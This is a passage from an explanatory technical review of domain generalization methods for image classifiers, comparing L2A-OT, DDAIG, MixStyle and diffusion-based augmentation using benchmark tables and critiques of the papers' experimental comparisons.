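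L2A-OT's batches are also small, with 8 images per domain on PACS, barely more than one per class. Salimans and colleagues found training unstable with 200 images per batch and needed thousands for their best results. Small batches probably do less harm in L2A-OT, because moving away from a distribution requires only a rough estimate of where it lies, while imitating one requires a precise estimate.

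### Why optimal transport?

Zhou and colleagues ruled out the f-divergences, a large family of measures of the difference between distributions, because they become unstable when maximized. The best known, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is a sum of terms of the form $p \log(p/q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same outcome. Maximizing it pushes $q$ toward zero wherever $p$ is above zero. With $p = 0.5$, the term is 1.96 for $q = 0.01$ and 4.26 for $q = 0.0001$, and it grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero. Minimizing the divergence is less prone to this problem because it brings $p$ and $q$ closer together.

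The argument holds for the Kullback-Leibler divergence but not for all f-divergences. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, for example, can't exceed $\log 2$. It has the opposite problem because it hardly changes once two distributions stop overlapping, so it would give the generator little guidance. The optimal transport distance still increases as they move farther apart.

Two further consequences follow from the formula for $d$. They are inferences from the mathematics, not findings of Zhou and colleagues.

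The cost is cosine distance, which lies between 0 and 2, so $W$ is at most 2 and $d$ at most 4. If the features are never negative, as in many networks, the limits are 1 for $W$ and 2 for $d$. Unlike DDAIG's domain loss, the novelty and diversity losses are therefore bounded, and they can't grow large enough to overwhelm the losses that protect the labels.

The other is less welcome, because a novel domain scores higher if its images resemble one another. This happens because $W(B, B')$, the distance between two generated batches, enters $d$ with a minus sign. In the example above, a generator that gave all its images identical features, without changing their average distance from the originals, would raise $d$ from 0.3 to 0.5. Salimans and colleagues call this term "repulsive" because their method minimizes $d$, so the term pushes generated images apart and prevents shrinking. L2A-OT maximizes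 $d$, so the same term pulls the images together and encourages shrinking.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. The cycle and classification losses keep the content varied, since an image of a 7 has to stay recoverable and recognizable, but they do less to keep the style varied. Variety in style therefore has to come mainly from having several novel domains, which the diversity loss pushes apart, rather than from within each one. A uniform style within a domain isn't necessarily bad, since real domains such as sketches are fairly uniform too.

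### Accuracy on unseen domains

L2A-OT beat the vanilla baseline and CrossGrad on all three classification test beds.

| Test bed | Vanilla (%) | CrossGrad (%) | L2A-OT (%) | L2A-OT's gain over vanilla (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits-DG | 73.7 | 75.8 | 78.1 | 4.4 |
| PACS | 79.5 | 80.7 | 82.8 | 3.3 |
| Office-Home | 64.7 | 64.4 | 65.6 | 0.9 |

On Digits-DG, the gains are 6.9 points on SVHN, 5.1 on MNIST-M, 4.6 on SYN and 0.9 on MNIST. On PACS, most of the improvement comes from art (77.0% to 83.3%) and sketches (69.2% to 73.6%), while accuracy on photos barely changes. The PACS average is 1.1 points above the published score of MetaReg, the strongest meta-learning method in the comparison. The Office-Home gains are small but occur on all four domains, ranging from 0.5 points on product pictures to 1.7 on artistic ones.

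For person re-identification, Zhou and colleagues compared L2A-OT with three domain adaptation methods, which had access to unlabeled images from the target dataset. All figures are mAP.

| Method | Uses target images | Market1501 to Duke (%) | Duke to Market1501 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATNet | Yes | 24.9 | 25.6 |
| CamStyle | Yes | 25.1 | 27.4 |
| HHL | Yes | 27.2 | 31.4 |
| Vanilla (OSNet) | No | 26.7 | 26.1 |
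| L2A-OT (OSNet) | No | 29.2 | 30.2 |

L2A-OT did better than all three on Duke and better than two of them on Market1501, without using target images. Much of this advantage comes from the network, since vanilla OSNet, also without target images, already beats ATNet in both directions and CamStyle in one. The fair comparison is between OSNet with and without L2A-OT, which shows a clear improvement of 2.5 points in one direction and 4.1 in the other.

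### Removing parts of the method

Zhou and colleagues used Digits-DG to find out which parts of L2A-OT are responsible for the gain.

| Training images | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Originals only (vanilla) | 73.7 |
| Originals and StarGAN images of the existing domains | 73.8 |
| Originals and L2A-OT images, without the cycle and classification losses | 73.9 |
| Originals and L2A-OT images | 78.1 |

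DDAIG left open whether it is useful to turn an image from one source domain into another. The StarGAN comparison suggests that it isn't for digits, where StarGAN's translations added 0.1 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that new domains matter far more than extra images of known ones, and they credit the 4.3-point difference to the novelty and diversity losses together.

Another possible explanation is that StarGAN changed the class of some images. As Choi and colleagues designed it, StarGAN has losses for realism, for reaching the right domain and for recovering the original image, but none for keeping the class label. If it turned some 7s into 1s, those errors could cancel the benefit of the good translations. This is plausible because L2A-OT's performance also drops to the baseline without its label-preserving losses. Testing a version of StarGAN with a classification loss would have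 settled the question.

Maximizing the distance alone barely improves accuracy, to 73.9%, because images can be very new and still be useless for teaching digits. Accuracy didn't fall below the baseline, perhaps because the classifier was also training on the original images. Both losses were absent, so this result can't be used to separate their effects.

Changing the number of novel domains made little difference, which leaves one less setting to tune. This result is slightly at odds with the idea that more domains are better. Possibly a few novel domains already cover most of what the generator can do under its constraints, and further ones mostly repeat them.

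### Are more source domains better?

L2A-OT is based on the idea that a classifier generalizes better the more domains it has seen. Zhou and colleagues tested this on MNIST-M, keeping the amount of training data equal. Training on three source domains beat the average pair by about four points, but the pair of MNIST and SYN did better still, at 59.1%.

When the number of images is fixed, adding SVHN replaces some MNIST and SYN images with house numbers. This could explain the lower score on MNIST-M, which consists of MNIST digits on a different background. But SVHN seems to add nothing for this target even when no images are removed, since the baseline with the full training data from all three sources reaches only 58.8%, no better than with MNIST and SYN alone.

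*Adaptive Domain Generalization via Online Disagreement Minimization* (2022) reports a similar test by other researchers on four datasets, including PACS and Office-Home, which also kept the total number of images roughly equal. Vanilla accuracy fell from 66.5% with three sources to 57.4% with two, averaged over the possible pairs. That drop is more than twice as large as the one on MNIST-M and is the best evidence for the premise.

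Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, compared one, two, three and six source domains on the same three classification test beds that L2A-OT used. They made the six-domain version with MixStyle, a later augmentation method. Adding domains usually reduced the gap between the error on the target and the training error on the sources, although the gap fluctuated for photos in PACS and changed little for clipart in Office-Home. This gap can also shrink because a more varied training set is harder to fit, without any improvement on the target.

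Some results suggest that adding source domains does not always help. *CIFAR-10-Warehouse* (2023) found, in experiments it describes as rough, that four sources were not necessarily better than a single source with about as many images. *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* (2023) describes a more informative test, in which models learned Chinese characters from printed fonts and then had to read handwriting. Adding a set of fonts close to handwriting improved every method, but adding fonts quite unlike it made several methods worse, including the vanilla baseline, despite the extra training data.

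Much the same seems to hold for artificial domains. *Pseudo Multi-Source Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that training on artificially generated domains sometimes beat training on several real ones, but that the outcome depended heavily on the starting source domain. L2A-OT's novelty loss can't adjust for this because it uses no target data. It pushes images in whatever direction most increases their distance from the sources, whether or not that direction leads toward the target.

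## How the two compare, and what later methods and tests showed

DDAIG and L2A-OT differ in nearly every component, yet they score about the same.

| | DDAIG | L2A-OT |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the generator | A limited change, added to the original image | A complete new image, given the label of a novel domain |
| What counts as new | The domain classifier fails to recognize the source domain | The batch is far from its source and from other novel domains |
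| What protects the label | A label classifier that trains at the same time | A fixed label classifier, and the need to recover the original |
| Digits-DG average (%) | 77.6 | 78.1 |
| PACS average (%) | 83.1 | 82.8 |
| Office-Home average (%) | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Market1501 to Duke, mAP (%) | 28.6 | 29.2 |
| Duke to Market1501, mAP (%) | 29.0 | 30.2 |

The difference on PACS is too small to favor either method. DDAIG's average is uncertain by about 0.3 points if the errors on the four domains are independent, and L2A-OT's scores come from three runs without confidence intervals. On Digits-DG, almost all of the difference comes from SYN, where L2A-OT scored 83.2% and DDAIG 81.0%. L2A-OT's lead in the Digits-DG average grows to about 1.3 points if DDAIG has to use one $\lambda$ for all targets. On Office-Home, the averages are similar, but DDAIG is 2.2 points better on Clipart, while L2A-OT is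 1.4 points better on artistic images and 1.0 on ordinary photographs.

The two methods may score similarly partly because their generators learned similar changes. According to Zhou and colleagues, L2A-OT's generator mostly varied background patterns and font colors on digits, and contrast and color on PACS. They concede that its novel domains don't look drastically different from one another. DDAIG also mainly changed color and texture. Both generators have to keep the object recognizable, and color and texture are probably the easiest things to change while doing so. If so, the choice between a domain classifier and optimal transport matters less than the two papers suggest.

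### Gaps in L2A-OT's comparisons

Neither paper compares the two methods. The L2A-OT paper presents its method as the first to approach domain generalization by synthesizing novel domains, but it doesn't cite DDAIG or include it in any table. The omission is odd because the same four people wrote both papers, and the DDAIG paper also describes its goal as turning source images into images from unseen domains. Work on the two may have overlapped, but the L2A-OT paper cites Zhou's 2021 survey, so the group revised it well after DDAIG came out. It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that L2A-OT was the first to synthesize novel domains by maximizing a distance between whole distributions.

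The paper also reports that L2A-OT is best on every domain of PACS. Its table leaves out MetaReg and D-SAM, which the paper cites and the DDAIG paper had included in its own comparison. MetaReg scored 83.7% on art, against L2A-OT's 83.3%, and D-SAM scored 77.8% on sketches, against 73.6%. MetaReg had extra training data, which is an argument for excluding it, but D-SAM did not. DDAIG also did better than L2A-OT on art and sketches. With all three methods included, L2A-OT leads only on cartoons and photos, and its lead over DDAIG on cartoons is 0.1 points.

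The vanilla classifier, CrossGrad and the two alignment methods have exactly the same PACS scores in both papers, although the training schedules differ. Zhou and colleagues trained for 25 epochs with 16 images per batch for DDAIG, and for 40 epochs with 24 images per batch for L2A-OT. New runs would be unlikely to match to the decimal on every domain, so the team probably reused the earlier scores in the L2A-OT paper. If so, some of L2A-OT's 3.3-point gain on PACS could come from longer training. The problem is smaller on Digits-DG and Office-Home, where the schedules are nearly the same.

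### MixStyle

If the useful changes are mostly to color, contrast and texture, a trained generator may not be necessary. *Domain Generalization with MixStyle* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presented a method that changes an image's style inside the classifier, without generating a new image.

A convolutional network represents an image as a stack of channels, each of which records how strongly some pattern appears at every position. Earlier research on style transfer had found that the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the early layers carry much of an image's style, while the arrangement of high and low values carries its content. MixStyle therefore mixes the means and standard deviations of two training images and leaves the arrangement alone. For a channel $x$ of one image and the same channel $x'$ of another,

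$$\text{MixStyle}(x) = \sigma_{\text{mix}}\, \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu_{\text{mix}},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and

$$\mu_{\text{mix}} = w\,\mu(x) + (1-w)\,\mu(x'), \qquad \sigma_{\text{mix}} = w\,\sigma(x) + (1-w)\,\sigma(x').$$

Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for a photo, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for a sketch. With $w = 0.5$, the mixed mean is 1.5 and the mixed standard deviation is 0.75. A position in the photo with the value 4 is two standard deviations above the mean. Its new value is 1.5 + 2 × 0.75 = 3, which is still two standard deviations above the new mean, so the pattern is preserved. The image keeps its label, and MixStyle is switched off at test time.

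MixStyle has no loss term to protect the label, so its accuracy depends on where the mixing takes place. Mixing after the first three of ResNet-18's four groups of layers gave a PACS average of 82.8%, but mixing after the fourth as well lowered it to 75.6%, below the vanilla model's 79.5%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the fourth group, which they say mainly represents the label.

MixStyle's 82.8% average, equal to L2A-OT's, came from pairing images at random, without domain labels. Pairing images from different domains raised it to 83.7%, slightly above both L2A-OT and DDAIG, although the MixStyle paper lists only L2A-OT. MixStyle needs a few lines of code, while L2A-OT takes much more memory and training time because it must train a generator.

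The comparison is less clear in re-identification. With OSNet, MixStyle raised mAP by 1.4 points when trained on Market1501 and tested on Duke, and by 5.0 in the other direction, compared with 2.5 and 4.1 for L2A-OT. L2A-OT's final scores were higher, but it started from a stronger baseline.

The DDAIG paper left open whether any strong variation in the training images would improve accuracy. The MixStyle experiments help answer this. They included five general-purpose techniques, such as cutting out parts of an image or blending two images, and all five scored below the vanilla baseline on PACS, so the kind of variation clearly matters. But none of the five specifically changes style, and random changes in color could still work as well as learned ones.

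MixStyle also casts some doubt on Zhou and colleagues' conclusion from L2A-OT's StarGAN test, that images in the styles of known domains add almost nothing. MixStyle draws $w$ from a distribution that favors extreme values. By calculation, $w$ is below 0.1 or above 0.9 about four times in five, so an image usually keeps nearly all of its own style or takes on nearly all of another's. This is close to translation between source domains, and it improved results on PACS by more than four points. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the StarGAN test used digits and mixing at several layers can still produce new combinations. But the StarGAN result may not hold beyond digits.

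By 2021, Zhou had become less enthusiastic about learned generators. In their survey, Zhou and colleagues call the results promising but name efficiency as a main concern, because these methods require training heavy image-to-image networks. They still list synthesizing novel domains as a research direction, saying that existing work had only "roughly explored" it and left much room for improvement. They also ask for more methods that, unlike DDAIG and L2A-OT, work without domain labels, because it is hard to tell which domain a picture from the internet belongs to.

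### DomainBed and a stronger baseline

All of these gains are relative to a vanilla classifier, so a better vanilla classifier could shrink them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test suite, DomainBed, to compare DG methods with ERM under equal conditions. Its first version, from July 2020, covered nine methods (including ERM), seven datasets and three model-selection rules. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for every method and target domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

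With source validation, ERM averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets. The best of the other eight methods, an alignment method called CORAL, averaged 67.2%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules.

Neither DDAIG nor L2A-OT was among the nine. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite DDAIG's published 65.5% as the best earlier result on Office-Home and report 67.5% for their own ERM. On PACS, their ERM reached 85.7%, compared with DDAIG's published 83.1%. DomainBed uses ResNet-50, a larger network than the ResNet-18 in the DDAIG and L2A-OT papers, so these results are not directly comparable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say their result doesn't refute earlier work, since other methods might also improve with the same techniques.

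One of those techniques is color augmentation, which DomainBed's ERM applies by randomly changing the colors of training images and turning 10% of them gray. In the DDAIG paper, the only standard augmentations for the PACS classifiers were random cropping and flipping. If learned generators help mainly by varying color and texture, ordinary color changes might provide part of the same benefit with almost no extra computation. Testing this would require adding DDAIG or L2A-OT to a baseline that already uses color changes.

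DomainBed also shows that the rule for selecting hyperparameters affects accuracy. ERM's PACS average was 83.3% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose hyperparameters with a held-out source domain, 85.7% with source validation and 87.1% with the oracle. This 3.8-point spread is larger than the PACS gain reported for either DDAIG or L2A-OT, so DDAIG's unstated selection rule could matter as much as the method itself.

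Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that specialized domain generalization methods often do no better than empirical risk minimization with larger networks and a thorough hyperparameter search. They recommend testing methods on several architectures with the same model selection rule.

The later scores for DDAIG and L2A-OT described here cannot replace such a test, because DomainBed quotes DDAIG's published results and the MixStyle paper repeats L2A-OT's published average. DDAIG is easier to rerun from its paper, which links to code, and Zhou's toolbox *Dassl* also includes it. The L2A-OT paper says its implementation builds on *Dassl* but doesn't link to the code.

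### Generators trained on web images

Both generators learn to make new images from the source images alone. More recent methods start from a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures, which can turn pure noise into a new picture that fits a text prompt. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the popular Stable Diffusion models were trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. Such a model can already draw a dog in many styles, so the problem becomes choosing which pictures to generate.

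In September 2026, Xu, Cheng and colleagues proposed *PAPT++*, which generates images that are hard for the classifier. It first generates 32 reference images per class, using one loss to make them fit the class name and another to make them differ from one another. It then adjusts the diffusion model to produce images with a high classification loss, while a further loss keeps them close to the references. The classifier trains on the source and generated images, and the updated classifier guides the next round, for eight rounds in total.

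This is nearly the reverse of L2A-OT, whose classification loss steers the generator away from hard images. PAPT++ can use the classifier to look for hard images because it preserves the label mainly by tying the generated images to the reference images. This protection is imperfect, but removing it made the results worse. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognized the intended class in 87.5% of the generated PACS images with the tie to the references and 61.8% without it.

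The main PACS experiments train the classifier on a single domain and test it on the other three. This is harder than the setup used for DDAIG and L2A-OT, so the scores are not comparable. The results with ResNet-18 were as follows.

| The only source domain | ERM (%) | PAPT++ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 65.38 | 70.01 |
| Cartoon | 64.20 | 80.45 |
| Photo | 33.65 | 61.08 |
| Sketch | 34.15 | 82.18 |
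| Average | 49.34 | 73.43 |

With ResNet-50, the average rose from 66.90% to 79.37%.

Most of this improvement comes from having a pre-trained generator that can produce images of the classes, and little comes from the search for hard images. In a separate set of runs with ResNet-18, Xu and colleagues got 46.60% from the source images alone and 67.49% after adding only the reference images. The complete method reached 73.43%, or 72.67% without the term that rewards difficulty.

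Using a diffusion model changes what "unseen" means, because the generator can supply labelled pictures from a target domain even though the researchers never use the target images in PACS. The largest gain by far, 48 points, is for the classifier trained only on sketches. Its targets include photos, and the basic prompt in PAPT++ is "a photo of a" followed by the class name. Other methods go further. For example, GIF, one of seven that Li and colleagues compare, builds its prompts from word lists that include "an oil painting of", which names the target domain when the target is paintings. The diffusion model's training data may even contain some of the test images.

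The classifiers in the DDAIG and L2A-OT papers also started from ImageNet photos, so the boundary between seen and unseen domains was never strict. But a generator trained on captioned web images has been trained on photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, which are all the kinds of image in PACS. A high PACS score for a method that uses such a generator shows that the method can draw on what the generator learned, which is useful to someone who needs to classify paintings. It is weak evidence that the method would work on a kind of image missing from the generator's training data.

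Office-Home allows a more direct comparison because Xu and colleagues also used the usual test with three source domains there. With ResNet-50, PAPT++ scored 72.36% and ERM 67.00%. The highest score in their tables was 72.40%, from another diffusion method, DomainFusion. With ResNet-18, DDAIG and L2A-OT had scored 65.5% and 65.6%, so plain ERM with ResNet-50 scored higher than both, and the best methods scored about seven points higher. Larger pre-trained networks would probably do better still.

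By domain, PAPT++ improved on ERM by 11.4 points on artistic images and by about 5 on product pictures and photographs, but on Clipart it scored 53.26%, slightly below ERM's 53.50%. Clipart was the only domain in this dataset where DDAIG gained substantially. MixStyle averaged 60.40% in the same table, well below ERM. Its success on PACS evidently doesn't carry over to a dataset whose domains differ less in style.

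Diffusion models also have trouble with subjects that were rare in their training data. Li and colleagues give the example of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, for which a pre-trained model often fails to produce meaningful images. Researchers can fine-tune the model on real images, but if they have only a few, it may overfit and produce less varied images. A generator trained on web images is much less useful for problems like the blood-cell sorting that started DG than for paintings of dogs.
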